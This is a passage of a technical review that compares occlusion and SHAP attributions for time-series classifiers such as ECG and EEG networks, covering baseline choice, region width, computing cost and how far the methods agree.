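A Shapley value gives every coalition size equal weight, so a fifth of the weight lies on comparisons in which at most ten of the fifty regions, or two seconds of the recording, are intact. KernelSHAP's regression puts even more weight on very small and very large coalitions. Excluding the empty and full coalitions, about 27% of its total weight lies on signals with five or fewer intact regions. Ordinary training does not determine how a network should respond to one second of ECG surrounded by nine seconds of zeros.

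SHAP averages over many altered signals, while an occlusion score rests on a single one, and this averaging can greatly reduce edge effects. Suppose every border between original and replacement values adds 0.3 to the logit, whatever the rest of the signal contains. Replacing one region in the middle of the recording creates two borders, so its occlusion score is 0.6 too low. In SHAP, a border exists between regions 12 and 13 when exactly one of them is intact. In half of all orders, region 12 is restored before region 13 and creates the border, which adds 0.3. In the other half, it is restored after region 13 and removes the border, which subtracts 0.3. The two cases cancel, so the Shapley value contains no edge effect.

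This cancellation depends on edges having the same effect in every context, so it fails if the network responds differently to an edge in an otherwise normal ECG than to one among 25 others. DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP don't average over coalitions in this way, so the argument doesn't cover them. With occlusion, the ranking doesn't change if every region's score is too low by the same amount, but in practice the jumps differ in size because some borders fall on a wave and others on the resting line.

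Each method is therefore more exposed to a different masking artefact. Occlusion stays close to the real recording, but the two edges of the masked stretch affect its results in full. SHAP can average out simple edge effects, but it depends on how the network behaves on nearly empty signals. Frye and colleagues' outlier experiment, described above, shows how severe this dependence can be.

### How far do the replacements stray from real signals?

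Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations*, directly measured how far altered signals are from the original data. They kept the parts of each signal that an explanation marked as important and filled the rest in four ways. Their first measure estimates the log-likelihood of each altered signal, which is higher when many real signals resemble it. The second, maximum mean discrepancy, compares the altered signals as a group with the real ones and is 0 when the two groups have the same distribution. The table shows the results for one of their four simulated datasets, which has single-channel signals of 200 samples.

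| Replacement | Log-likelihood (higher is closer) | Maximum mean discrepancy (lower is closer) |
|---|---|---|
| Zeros | −90.1 | 0.167 |
| Mean | −83.0 | 0.111 |
| Values drawn from the data distribution | −100.1 | 0.009 |
| Generated infill | −57.9 | 0.078 |

Drawing replacement values from the data gave the lowest, and so worst, log-likelihood in all four datasets, but the smallest discrepancy of the three simple rules in three of them. This is probably because the drawn values have the right overall spread, but each signal combines parts that don't belong together. The log-likelihood seems more relevant here because a network classifies one signal at a time. By that measure, values taken from real data aren't necessarily safer than a constant.

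Generated infill had the highest log-likelihood in all four datasets, which is partly expected because Zheng and colleagues trained the generator to match the data distribution. They also trained it to preserve the classifier's original prediction. That suits their purpose of showing that the marked parts are enough for the prediction, but it would be a mistake to use such a generator to remove evidence, because it has learned to restore that evidence.

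### Changing the baseline and watching the result

If the replacement rule matters as much as the method, changing the rule alone should change the explanations noticeably. Resta and colleagues tested this with occlusion on classifiers of single heartbeats. Replacing windows with zeros or with the dataset's average value gave accuracies that differed by only 1% to 4%. Zeros lowered accuracy more, especially in narrow windows. Edge artefacts would produce this pattern, since a narrow window removes less information but still has two edges, but zeros might also remove more information than the average does.

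In another task, their networks predicted chest vibrations caused by the heartbeat from an ECG and a breathing signal. When they replaced the whole ECG with zeros, the convolutional autoencoder's error on the validation recordings rose from 1.32 to 2.42. With the average value it rose to 1.87, so the ECG appeared twice as important with zeros. On the test recordings, the two replacements gave almost identical errors of 2.130 and 2.135. The choice of baseline can therefore have a large effect on one set of recordings and almost none on another, even for the same network.

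Kim and Park (2026), in *GroupSegment-SHAP*, examined the corresponding choice for SHAP, which is the background set. They took one test signal from each of four datasets (smartphone motion, electricity transformers, ECGs and share prices) and computed its map with ten background sets. They compared the maps by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two maps have the same pattern regardless of scale. KernelSHAP's maps changed the most. Methods that score whole windows, including Kim and Park's own, gave more stable maps.

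The study's software filled gaps with the average of the background set, so switching between the ten sets changed only the fill values, yet KernelSHAP's maps still changed. Part of this instability may come from the size of the units, because KernelSHAP scored every value separately (12,000 for an ECG with 1,000 time steps and 12 leads) while the other methods scored larger units. The test also used only one signal per dataset and a recurrent network, so it is weak evidence about convolutional networks in general.

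Kim and Park also changed the replacement rule on the transformer data. They ran a deletion test, removing the highest-scored parts first and measuring how fast the network's error grew. The total growth was 4.0% smaller with zeros than with averages, and 4.8% smaller with noise. Zero and average baselines often perform this similarly, which is the main argument against considering the baseline decisive.

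Zheng and colleagues found cases on both sides. They used three explanation methods to select the most important 10% of each signal, replaced those samples, and measured how well the classifier still performed. Lower performance means that the replacement did more damage.

| Dataset | Replacement | Dynamask | TimeX | TimeX++ | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epilepsy (EEG) | Mean | 0.816 | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.939 |
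| Epilepsy (EEG) | Zeros | 0.361 | 0.454 | 0.355 | 0.940 |
| Wafer (factory sensors) | Mean | 0.488 | 0.463 | 0.410 | 0.993 |
| Wafer (factory sensors) | Zeros | 0.488 | 0.465 | 0.400 | 0.992 |

On the EEG data, filling the removed stretch with zeros instead of averages changed the result by 0.40 to 0.49, while switching between explanation methods changed it by at most 0.10. On the factory data, switching the replacement rule changed the result by at most 0.01, and switching the explanation method changed it by up to 0.09. The effect of the replacement rule therefore depends on the data. The random selections gave nearly the same results under both rules, so a quick test on random samples wouldn't have revealed the problem with the EEG data.

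These results don't settle the comparison between SHAP and occlusion, because none of the studies computed both kinds of map for the same network under the same set of replacement rules. The EEG figures also don't show why the classifier's performance fell further with zeros, which may have removed more evidence or added a misleading pattern.

### An experiment that separates artefact from information

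Simulated ECGs could settle the question, because the experimenter can change a sign without cutting the signal. Suppose a simulator can give each recording any combination of a raised ST segment, a missing P wave and a misshapen beat, with each sign confined to its own region. Each recording then has eight versions, all smooth and similar to the training data.

1. Train a network on such recordings, with all eight combinations in the training data.
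2. Run it on all eight versions of each test recording. The outputs give u(S) for every combination of signs, which is enough to calculate exact occlusion scores and Shapley values without any replacement values. These are the reference scores.
3. Calculate occlusion and SHAP scores for the same regions in the usual way, using zeros, averages, noise, interpolation, copied samples and generated infill in turn. Any difference from the reference scores is an artefact.
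4. Repeat step 3 with faded borders. The part of the difference that disappears comes from the edges.
5. Train a second network that also receives recordings with masked regions during training, and repeat steps 2 to 4 with its own reference scores. If its artefacts are much smaller, unfamiliar inputs caused most of the original ones.

The missing P wave tests the problem with flat stretches. If the network uses this absence, the reference score for it would be positive, but SHAP and occlusion would both score it close to zero with a zero baseline. Masking a region without any sign is another check, because its score should be zero under every replacement rule.

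The experiment would also test the original claim. If the scores vary more between replacement rules than between SHAP and occlusion, the choice of rule matters more than the choice of method. Testing a range of constants would be more informative than testing zero alone. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (2025) describes a range from −2 to 2 for signals with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.

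If a sign appears in every beat of a real recording, a user can estimate how much the cuts themselves affect the output by replacing a region with the same part of another beat from the same patient and leaving the borders unsmoothed. The sign is still present, so any change in the output comes mainly from the splice and from ordinary variation between beats. If replacing the region with zeros changes the output no more than this swap does, the resulting score is not evidence that the region matters.

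## Region width and computing cost

Users of SHAP and occlusion choose the length of each region. Changing the length can change the map even if the network, the recording and the replacement values stay the same. Shorter regions also take more computation, because there are more of them and the network has to run more times.

### Too narrow and too wide

Suppose a T wave lasts 100 samples, and a network recognises it, adding 2 to the logit, as long as any 40 of them are intact. An occlusion window of 50 samples always leaves at least half of the wave, so every window scores 0 and the wave looks irrelevant. A window of 100 samples placed exactly over the wave scores 2. If two adjacent 100-sample windows meet in the middle of the wave, each covers only half of it and both score 0. Moving the 100-sample window in steps of 50 samples solves this, because one position always covers at least 75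 samples of the wave.

SHAP handles narrow regions better than occlusion does. Suppose the wave is divided into ten regions of 10 samples, any four of which are enough for the network. When the software restores the regions in random order, the logit rises by 2 as the fourth one returns. Each region is equally likely to be fourth, so each has a Shapley value of 0.2, and the ten values still add up to 2. Occlusion would score every region 0, because the other nine are enough. But Shapley values shrink as the regions get narrower, and random sampling error can hide small values.

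Regions that are too wide blur both maps. A region of 500 samples covers more than one heartbeat, so the P wave, the spike and the T wave share one score. If the P wave raises the logit by 1 and the T wave lowers it by 1, that score can be 0 even though the network uses both.

Researchers can often choose a width from what they know about the signal. Chen, Yu and Muttaqi (2026), in *Post-Hoc Uncertainty-Aware Explanations for Deployed Power Quality Disturbance Classifiers via Laplace Approximation*, explain a convolutional network that recognises disturbances in mains voltage. The voltage completes 50 cycles a second and is sampled 3,200 times a second, so they chose an occlusion window of 64 samples, or one cycle, and moved it 8 samples at a time. Brain recordings have no such natural unit. *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models* presents its 50-sample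 window as a compromise, since a wider one may hide local patterns and a narrower one may barely disturb patterns that are spread out in time.

*SSET* (2024), which explains networks that recognise emotions from physiological signals, used 200 test signals to measure how many time steps must be replaced to lower the score of the predicted class. Replacing 11 steps (just over a second) was enough in most cases in one dataset, and 8 steps (less than a second) were usually enough in another. The task was similar, so a width that works for one dataset may need checking before it is used on another.

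### Beats that carry the same evidence

Widening a region can also remove the disagreement between SHAP and occlusion. In the earlier example of two beats with the same anomaly, occlusion gave each beat 0, SHAP gave each 0.3, and both gave the weaker sign C a score of 0.2. If the two beats form one region, the output is 0.6 with only that region intact, 0.2 with only C intact and 0.8 with both. The contributions add up, so occlusion and SHAP both give 0.6 to the beats and 0.2 to C.

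A single window can easily cover both beats if they are neighbours. If one is at second two and the other at second seven, the window must be more than five seconds long. It then also removes the five or six beats in between, and if C is among them, more than half of the recording gets a score of 0.8. A window short enough to locate one beat leaves the other intact and scores 0, so no width gives both a correct score and a precise location for beats this far apart.

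The formulas of both methods also allow a unit made of separate stretches, such as the T wave of every beat. The user must then decide which stretches belong together before seeing any scores. A unit that leaves out one beat with the same anomaly would again get an occlusion score of 0.

Averaging an ECG's beats removes the repetition, but the network can no longer use the rhythm. Turbé, Bjelogrlic and colleagues (2022) compared explanation methods partly on ECGs in *InterpretTime*. In the version published in 2023, they cut out each beat from 0.35 seconds before its spike to 0.55 seconds after it, averaged the beats in each lead, and had the network classify the average beat.

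### Classes without a decisive region

Some diagnoses depend on the relation between all the beats. Atrial fibrillation makes the intervals between beats irregular, and a ten-second recording may contain eleven of them. Replacing one spike in the middle with a flat line merges two of these into one long interval and leaves the other nine unchanged. The rhythm is still irregular, perhaps more than before, so the spike's occlusion score may be zero or negative even though the timing of the spikes is the main evidence.

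Evidence in a signal's frequency behaves similarly, as in the mains-voltage network of Chen, Yu and Muttaqi. Its last pooling layer keeps only the largest response of each of 128 filters across the recording. A harmonic distortion, a fast ripple on top of the normal voltage, can fill the whole recording and produce nearly the same response in every cycle, so replacing one cycle barely lowers the maximum. Any change in the output must then come mostly from the edges of the window. By contrast, a window over a short burst that occurs only once removes the maximum. One window width can therefore work well for some classes of the same network and fail for others.

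If each cycle were a region, SHAP would spread the credit for the ripple evenly over the recording. This flat map would be correct, since no cycle matters more than another, but an engineer couldn't tell from it that the network relies on the ripple's frequency. Replacing one frequency band throughout the recording, instead of one stretch of time, would test that directly.

In the simulated data from the published version of *InterpretTime*, evidence may have no fixed importance even though its location is known. Each example lasts one second and has six channels of 500 samples. Two of the channels each contain a 100-sample burst with a frequency between 10 and 50 Hz, and the class depends on whether the two frequencies add up to at least 60 Hz.

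- If the first burst has a frequency of 50, the second can only bring the sum to 60 or more. The first burst alone settles the class.
- If both have a frequency of 30, the network needs both bursts to know the class.
- Replacing 25 samples of a burst with a frequency of 50 leaves seven and a half of its ten cycles, so the network can probably still measure the frequency.

### Equal lengths or meaningful borders?

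If the placement of region borders matters, algorithms that search for good borders should produce better explanations than dividing the signal into regions of equal width. Papadeas, Serramazza and colleagues (2025) tested this on five datasets in *An Empirical Evaluation of Factors Affecting SHAP Explanation of Time Series Classification*.

| Dataset | Signal | Channels | Samples per channel | Classes |
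|---|---|---|---|---|
| GunPoint | Hand position while drawing a gun or pointing | 1 | 150 | 2 |
| UWAVE | Acceleration of a hand making gestures | 3 | 315 | 8 |
| EOG | Voltage around the left eye | 2 | 1,250 | 12 |
| KeplerLightCurves | Brightness of stars | 1 | 4,767 | 7 |
| MilitaryPress | Height of eight body points during an exercise | 8 | 161 | 4 |

One study compared cutting the signal into equal lengths with seven algorithms that look for natural borders. These include ClaSP, which trains a classifier to tell apart the stretches on either side of a possible border; greedy Gaussian segmentation, which fits a separate normal distribution to each segment; and bottom-up segmentation, which starts with many tiny segments and merges neighbours. The four classifiers being explained were a residual convolutional network (ResNet), MiniRocket (which feeds the responses of many convolutional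 filters to a linear model), a random forest and QUANT, which uses quantiles of the signal. For each combination of segmentation and classifier, the researchers estimated Shapley values by sampling orders in which to add segments, replacing missing segments with either zeros or the average training signal. They judged the resulting maps with two families of deletion tests.

For most pairs of dataset and classifier, neither the segmentation algorithm nor the replacement values made much difference. Segments of equal length usually did as well as or better than those from algorithms that need more computation, partly because those algorithms often produced segments of similar length. Papadeas and colleagues conclude that the number of segments matters more than the method. They report detailed results for the methods but no systematic comparison of different numbers of segments, so the claim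 about number has less support.

The exceptions included MiniRocket on GunPoint and MilitaryPress, and ResNet on the star data, which had the longest signals in the study. On the star data, three algorithms produced very uneven segments. Their maps did worse than the others when SHAP used zeros and the deletion test filled the removed samples with Gaussian noise. They did better when the test used the overall mean, especially if SHAP had used the average signal. The best borders therefore depended on how the researchers measured quality. Zeros and the average signal usually performed about equally well as SHAP replacements, and where they differed substantially, the average signal scored better on most measures. On GunPoint with MiniRocket, however, the average signal scored better in one family of tests and zeros in the other.

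Uneven segments also complicate deletion tests, which remove individual samples and so need a score for each one. Suppose a segment of 400 samples has a Shapley value of 0.4 and a segment of 20 samples has 0.2. If each sample gets its segment's full value, the test removes all 400 samples of the long segment first. Dividing each value by the segment's length gives 0.001 per sample in the long segment and 0.01 in the short one, which reverses the order. The sample scores in each segment then also add up to its Shapley value.

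This normalisation improved the results for most datasets, with the largest gains for algorithms that produced uneven segments. It changed almost nothing when segments had equal lengths, because every value was divided by the same number. The improvement is partly due to the test, which rewards a large effect per removed sample. A cardiologist who wants to know whether the whole T wave matters more than the whole P wave needs the unnormalised scores.

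### Borders learned from the data

On their electricity-transformer data, Kim and Park found that the benefit of natural borders depended on how the channels were grouped. They compared segments that start where the signal's distribution changes with the same number of equal segments, both for groups of channels that vary together and for separate channels. The scores below measure how much the network's error grew in a deletion test, so higher is better.

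| | Borders at changes in the signal | Equal lengths |
|---|---|---|
| Channels grouped | 25.86 | 23.25 |
| Channels separate | 18.15 | 20.79 |

Placing segment borders where the signal changes helped when channels were grouped, but did worse than equal-length segments when channels were separate. Another test on the same data varied the minimum segment length from 4 to 16 time steps in signals of 128 steps. The result was best at 10 steps, 6% lower at 4 and 8% lower at 16. These differences are slightly larger than those between replacement values in the earlier test on the same data. All of these tests used a recurrent network.

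A larger benchmark gave a similar result. In *MotionBench-XAI*, Papillon, Cornelis and Miolane (2026) simulated five datasets whose distributions let them calculate the average replacement signal exactly, and therefore reference Shapley values. They trained three types of network on each dataset, including a one-dimensional convolutional one, and compared ten ways of calculating SHAP scores. The quality of the scores depended more on how they grouped the inputs (by time window, body joint or both) than on the replacement rule. Replacements from a generative model helped only if that model was accurate.

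Part of the grouping effect may come from the number of units, because four time windows have only 16 coalitions, whereas 17 joints in four windows make 68 units and require sampling. The task may also contribute, because the class always depended on the position of one joint averaged over the whole sequence. The simulated sequences were only 16 or 20 time steps long, much shorter than an ECG.

*SHAPEX* (Huang, Jin and colleagues, 2025) provides the strongest evidence for learned borders. Its method first learns a small set of shapelets, short shapes that help to distinguish the classes. It then slides each shapelet along a new signal, marks the stretches that match it and calculates Shapley values with these stretches as regions. Linear interpolation fills the removed regions. On two real datasets, the method did better than versions of it that used equal segments. This doesn't contradict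 the study by Papadeas and colleagues, whose algorithms looked for changes in the signal without using class information.

Huang and colleagues also tested the maps on heartbeats in which experts had marked the important part. They measured agreement by the area under the precision–recall curve, where 1 is perfect. ShapeX scored 0.723 for a transformer, 0.720 for a convolutional network and 0.721 for a recurrent network, while Integrated Gradients scored 0.418, 0.495 and 0.504. Huang and colleagues see the stability of ShapeX as a sign of robustness, but it may also be a weakness, because the maps may mostly reflect the data. The shapelets come from the labelled data, not from the network being explained, and three different networks may well use different parts of a heartbeat.

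The user also chooses the number of shapelets. With more of them, ShapeX found more of the marked samples but also highlighted more irrelevant ones. To save time, ShapeX includes in its coalitions only segments connected to the one it is scoring, directly or through others. The work per segment then grows in proportion to the number of segments instead of factorially. The result is no longer the full Shapley value, because these coalitions can miss interactions between unconnected beats. Excluding the time to learn the shapelets, ShapeX took 129 seconds to explain one simulated test set, compared with 50 for Integrated Gradients and 837 for Dynamask, a method that learns a mask for each signal.

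### Narrowing down to the regions that matter

Another way to save time is to start with wide regions and subdivide only the important ones. Elborough, Taylor and Humphries (2024) developed this method for DNA profiles in *A novel application of Shapley values for large multidimensional time-series data*. Forensic laboratories record these profiles as fluorescence in six dye channels, and a convolutional network classifies each point as part of a real DNA peak, background or an artefact. A profile has 31,200 points, but each classification uses only a window of 201 points in the six channels, so the rest can be left out of the explanation.

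1. Treat each of the six channels as a region, run the network on all 64 coalitions and calculate the Shapley values.
2. Keep the two channels with the values furthest from zero and cut each into three. This again gives six regions and 64 coalitions.
3. Keep the two most extreme of these regions, cut each into three and repeat the calculation.

The final regions are about 23 points long, roughly the width of a peak, and the search evaluates 192 coalitions. Cutting all six channels this finely at the start would give 54 regions and about 1.8 × 10¹⁶ coalitions. On a laptop with a powerful graphics card, explaining one data point took 1 second for all six classifications. Keeping three regions per round took 3 seconds and keeping four took 22, because the number of coalitions per round rises from 64 to 512 with three regions and 4,096 with four.

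In one example, the network classified a peak in the fourth channel as a pull-up, an artefact caused by a strong signal in another dye. The region around the peak scored −0.03, while the matching region in the sixth channel scored 0.94. Human readers also recognise a pull-up by looking at the matching region in other channels.

The search can miss evidence in the first round. If one part of a channel strongly supports the classification and another strongly opposes it, the channel's total may be close to zero, and the method never examines its parts. Dropped regions keep their original values in later rounds, so the final scores are Shapley values for only the last six regions, computed with the rest of the signal intact, as in occlusion.

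The same approach could work for the example ECG. Ten one-second regions need 1,024 coalitions. Keeping the best two and cutting each into five 0.2-second pieces needs another 1,024. These 2,048 runs give the same resolution as fifty regions, which would need 2⁵⁰ coalitions for exact Shapley values. But if every beat shows the same anomaly, the choice of the best two seconds is almost arbitrary. A search based on occlusion would do worse, because redundant beats would all score 0 in the first round.

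### Counting runs of the network

The number of runs depends on the number of regions, not directly on the length of the recording. The table gives the number of runs for one recording of 5,000 samples with a fixed baseline, and the time they take on a computer that processes 1,000 recordings a second.

| Method | Regions | Runs | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion, 50-sample window, stride 25 | 199 overlapping windows | 200 | 0.2 seconds |
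| Exact Shapley values | 10 | 1,024 | 1 second |
| Exact Shapley values | 100 | 2¹⁰⁰, about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | 4 × 10¹⁹ years |
| Shapley value sampling, 25 orders | 100 | About 2,500 | 2.5 seconds |

Occlusion requires (5,000 − 50)/25 + 1 = 199 runs, one per window, plus one run on the intact signal. Reducing the stride to one sample raises the total to 4,952 runs, so a very smooth occlusion map can take more computation than a coarse SHAP map. At ordinary settings, though, occlusion takes much less. *Scaling Time Series Classification via XAI-Driven Data Reduction* likewise describes feature ablation, which removes one region at a time, as much simpler and faster than SHAP. It also notes that scoring segments instead of single samples greatly reduces SHAP's running time.

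The number of model runs grows in proportion to the number of background signals. With 50 background signals, sampling 25 orders takes about 125,000 runs, or two minutes per recording. Papadeas and colleagues used a single background signal because, in preliminary tests, a set of random training signals took much longer and improved the results only marginally.

Papillon and colleagues save runs by averaging the replacement values first and running the network once on the result. This can change the answer. Suppose half of the background signals have a bump in a region, the other half have an equally large dip, and the network responds to either. The average output shows a response, but the average replacement is flat and produces none.

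Sampling fewer orders also takes less computing time, but it increases the random error, as the two-beat example shows. In each order, one beat gets the full 0.6 and the other gets nothing, so with few orders a beat's average can be far from 0.3. About 11% of maps made with 25 orders would rank one of the beats below the weak sign C, compared with fewer than 0.1% of maps made with 100 orders. In general, halving the random error takes four times as many orders. An occlusion map has no random error if the baseline is fixed.

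Better sampling can reduce the number of runs. *TempShap* (2026) lists several improvements that researchers have made since KernelSHAP appeared:

- Paired sampling evaluates each coalition together with its opposite, which keeps exactly the regions that the first one replaces.
- Leverage-score sampling prefers the coalitions that most influence the regression.
- Amortisation trains a second network to predict the Shapley values, so that explaining a new signal takes only one run of that network.

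Orders can also be paired. If no interaction involves more than two regions, one order and its reverse give the exact Shapley values, because region A returns before region B in one order and after it in the other. For 100 regions this takes 200 runs, the same as the occlusion sweep in the table. Interactions among three or more regions require more pairs.

### What the shortcuts cost in accuracy

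The benchmark by Turbé and colleagues shows how much quality the faster SHAP algorithms can lose. Its deletion test uses random replacement values and plots the fall in predicted probability as a share of the original. The score is the area under this curve, so higher is better.

The 2022 preprint used three simulated datasets. For the published version, Turbé and colleagues created a new simulated dataset, changed how they calculate the area and added random replacement to the training, so that the altered signals would resemble the training data. The two versions' scores are therefore not comparable. The table shows the results for convolutional networks. Ford A contains measurements from a car subsystem, and the ECG task is to detect right bundle branch block.

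| Method | 2022, simulated (average) | 2023, simulated | 2023, Ford A | 2023, ECG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley value sampling | 0.888 | 0.757 | 0.499 | 0.341 |
| DeepSHAP | Not tested | 0.717 | 0.487 | 0.465 |
| GradientSHAP | 0.829 | 0.673 | 0.419 | 0.357 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.886 | 0.659 | 0.485 | 0.313 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.630 | 0.335 | 0.247 | 0.025 |
| Random scores | 0.606 | 0.312 | 0.214 | 0.047 |

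KernelSHAP did hardly better than random scores on the simulated data and worse than random on the ECGs. It estimates the same Shapley values as Shapley value sampling, and in the published version both used the average signal as their baseline. With enough coalitions, their maps would be identical, so the gap between 0.757 and 0.335 must come from estimation error. The likely cause is that KernelSHAP scored each of the 3,000 values in a simulated signal separately. A regression with 3,000 unknown scores needs at least about 3,000 coalitions to have a unique solution.

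Kim and Park's results support this explanation. On the transformer data, KernelSHAP was the fastest method, at 0.026 seconds per signal when it sampled 50 coalitions for 896 separate values. TimeSHAP, which scores time steps, took 2 seconds, and WindowSHAP, which scores fixed windows, took 0.53. KernelSHAP also had the worst deletion result, 10.3 compared with 14.9 for TimeSHAP and 17.3 for WindowSHAP. The poor scores in both studies are a reason not to use KernelSHAP on thousands of single samples with few sampled coalitions. With ten regions, it can evaluate all 1,024 coalitions and return the exact Shapley values.

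DeepSHAP and GradientSHAP lost much less on the simulated data, and both beat Shapley value sampling on the ECGs. The comparison isn't quite fair, because these two methods used 50 random signals as their background instead of the single average, and their advantage on the ECGs may come from that difference rather than the algorithm. Turbé and colleagues found Shapley value sampling the slowest of the methods, so for a convolutional network DeepSHAP looks like a reasonable substitute when time is short.

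Neither version of the benchmark included occlusion. The later benchmark by Papillon and colleagues didn't either, since all ten of its methods calculate Shapley values. It is therefore unclear how an occlusion map made with 200 runs would have scored against the SHAP maps in either benchmark.

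## How far the two methods agree on real signals

An occlusion map and a SHAP map of the same recording can differ because of replacement values, region widths and interactions between regions. Theory doesn't settle how large the difference is for trained networks and recorded signals, and researchers have rarely measured it. Most comparisons on signals compare SHAP variants with each other or with gradient methods, without occlusion. A 2026 study of brain recordings compared SHAP with occlusion and found only moderate agreement, but its design cannot separate the reasons.

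### Measures of agreement

Kendall's tau is the number of pairs of regions that two rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Top-k overlap is the share of the k highest-ranked regions that two maps have in common.

Suppose occlusion ranks five regions in the order A, B, C, D, E and SHAP ranks them A, C, B, E, D. Two of the ten pairs are swapped, so tau is (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. The top-two overlap is 0.5, because only A is in both lists, but the top-three overlap is 1. An overlap is therefore hard to interpret without knowing k, the number of top regions compared, and the overlap expected by chance. Two random rankings share on average 10% of their top five when there are 50 regions and 26% when there are 19.

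Spearman's rank correlation, another common measure, is usually higher than tau for the same two rankings. A tau of 0.40 typically goes with a Spearman correlation of about 0.57. Pearson correlation uses the scores themselves instead of their ranks, so a few tall peaks can dominate it.

### The disagreement problem outside signals

Data scientists have also seen explanation methods disagree on other kinds of data. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 of them for *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, and 21 had seen methods disagree about a prediction. All but one thought that scores from different methods were not directly comparable. They instead compared the top features, their order and their signs, which is a reason to measure agreement by ranks.

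Krishna and colleagues compared six methods, including KernelSHAP but not occlusion, on tabular data, text and images. For news sentences, most pairs of methods gave the same rank to fewer than one in ten of the top eleven words. For images, KernelSHAP and LIME (a method that fits a linear model to randomly altered inputs) had a Spearman correlation of 0.90 when both scored whole patches. Two gradient methods that scored single pixels had a correlation of 0.001. The two pairs contain different methods, so the size of the scored units is only one possible cause of the difference.

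In one study, 25 practitioners saw conflicting explanations and were asked which one they would rely on. In 86% of the answers, they used an arbitrary rule, such as picking their favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

Sarpong and Commey argue that a disagreement between methods is informative only when they share a value function, a baseline and a way of altering the input. A plain gradient and KernelSHAP compute different quantities, so there is no reason to expect them to produce the same ranking. Sarpong and Commey advise users to check that both methods explain the same output and score the same units before comparing how the methods remove features. Few comparisons on signals meet these conditions.

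### DeepSHAP and occlusion on brain recordings

In *Comparing Post-Hoc Explainable AI Methods for Interpreting Black-Box EEG Models*, Šarčević and Frid explain a network that detects depression. They used EEGs from 140 adults, 70 with moderate to severe depression and 70 healthy, recorded with 19 electrodes at 200 samples a second. They cut the first five minutes of each recording into two-second segments and trained InceptionTime, a convolutional network that applies filters of several lengths in parallel. They trained five copies and tested each on a different fifth of the people, held out from its training. On average, the copies classified 91% of people correctly.

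For DeepSHAP, Šarčević and Frid drew 40 random segments from the training data as the background set. For occlusion, they slid a window of 50 samples (a quarter of a second) along one electrode at a time in steps of 25, filled it with zeros and measured the fall in the class probability. That takes 15 windows per electrode and 285 per segment. They also ran three other methods:

- Integrated Gradients.
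- Grad-CAM, which uses gradients to weight the responses of the last convolutional layer.
- Permutation importance, which swaps an electrode's signal between segments and measures the change in probability.

For every method, they averaged the absolute values of the scores over time, over each person's segments and over the five networks, which left one score per electrode. The table shows how well the resulting rankings agreed.

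| Methods | Kendall's tau | Electrode pairs in the same order |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM | 0.93 | 96.5% |
| Integrated Gradients and permutation importance | 0.89 | 94.5% |
| Grad-CAM and permutation importance | 0.87 | 93.5% |
| DeepSHAP and each other method, including occlusion | 0.36–0.44 | 68–72% |

Two unrelated rankings would put half of the pairs in the same order on average. With 19 electrodes, the tau of unrelated rankings has a standard deviation of about 0.17, so DeepSHAP and occlusion agreed only loosely, though more than chance would explain. The 0.93 may overstate how closely the gradient methods agree. Grad-CAM shows when the evidence occurs but barely separates electrodes, so Šarčević and Frid supplemented it with the input multiplied by its gradient. Integrated Gradients with a baseline of zeros is also a product of the input and gradients, so the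 two rankings may agree partly because the formulas are similar.

#### Why the gap has no single cause

Šarčević and Frid suggest that DeepSHAP's results differed from those of the other methods because the methods make different assumptions. One such difference is that Shapley methods average over combinations of features, but DeepSHAP and occlusion also differed in other ways. DeepSHAP compared each segment with real EEG, whereas occlusion used zeros, which equalled each electrode's average because the software had normalised the signals. DeepSHAP also scored single samples while occlusion scored windows, which matters once the scores are converted to absolute values.

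Suppose a network is linear, both methods use zeros as the baseline, and 50 neighbouring samples from one electrode have DeepSHAP scores that alternate between +1 and −1. Replacing all 50 with zeros at once leaves the output unchanged, so occlusion gives the window a score of 0, while the mean absolute DeepSHAP score is 1. Both results are correct, but the electrode could rank near the top by DeepSHAP and near the bottom by occlusion.

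Neither difference is a sufficient explanation, though, because Integrated Gradients and permutation importance also differed in both replacement values and units, yet their tau was 0.89. To isolate the effect of Shapley averaging, one would need to estimate Shapley values by sampling for the same 50-sample windows, with the same zeros as replacement values and the same output as occlusion.

Averaging over time removes the dimension that matters most in many signals. Šarčević and Frid first looked at the maps over time, but found them unstable and without consistent short-term patterns, so they focused on electrodes and frequency bands. Their figures therefore measure agreement about where on the head the evidence lies, and two maps could rank the electrodes identically but highlight different moments.

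#### Evenly spread scores are easy to reorder

Šarčević and Frid also calculated the Gini coefficient of each method's electrode scores. It is 0 when all electrodes have the same score and approaches 1 when one electrode has the entire total. DeepSHAP had the lowest value, 0.185, and occlusion the highest, 0.234. DeepSHAP therefore spread its scores most evenly, but Šarčević and Frid misread its low value as a more concentrated distribution.

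The even spread may help explain the low tau. With a Gini coefficient of 0.185, two randomly chosen electrodes differ on average by about 40% of the mean score. The scores also varied between the five networks, with a standard deviation of more than half the mean. Averaging reduces this variation but doesn't remove it, so electrodes with similar scores can easily swap ranks. A swap at the bottom of the ranking affects tau as much as one at the top.

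The top of the ranking looks more stable. For people with depression, DeepSHAP highlighted two electrodes over the right temple, one at the right rear, one at the right front and one at the front midline. The same five lead the consensus ranking of all the methods, although DeepSHAP contributed to that consensus. On a measure that compares successively longer top-k lists, DeepSHAP scored in the middle of the group (0.349), between permutation importance (0.303) and occlusion (0.428). Someone who only wants to know which part of the head mattered might therefore draw similar conclusions from DeepSHAP and the other methods.

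### How much SHAP maps differ among themselves

To judge a tau of 0.4 between a SHAP map and an occlusion map, it helps to know how much two SHAP maps differ and how much any map changes after the network is retrained. Arends and colleagues measured both on ECGs, using 873,710 recordings from 192,257 patients. They reduced each ten-second recording to a single median beat. For each of nine diagnoses, they trained a 22-layer convolutional network ten times with different random starting weights, giving 90 networks in total.

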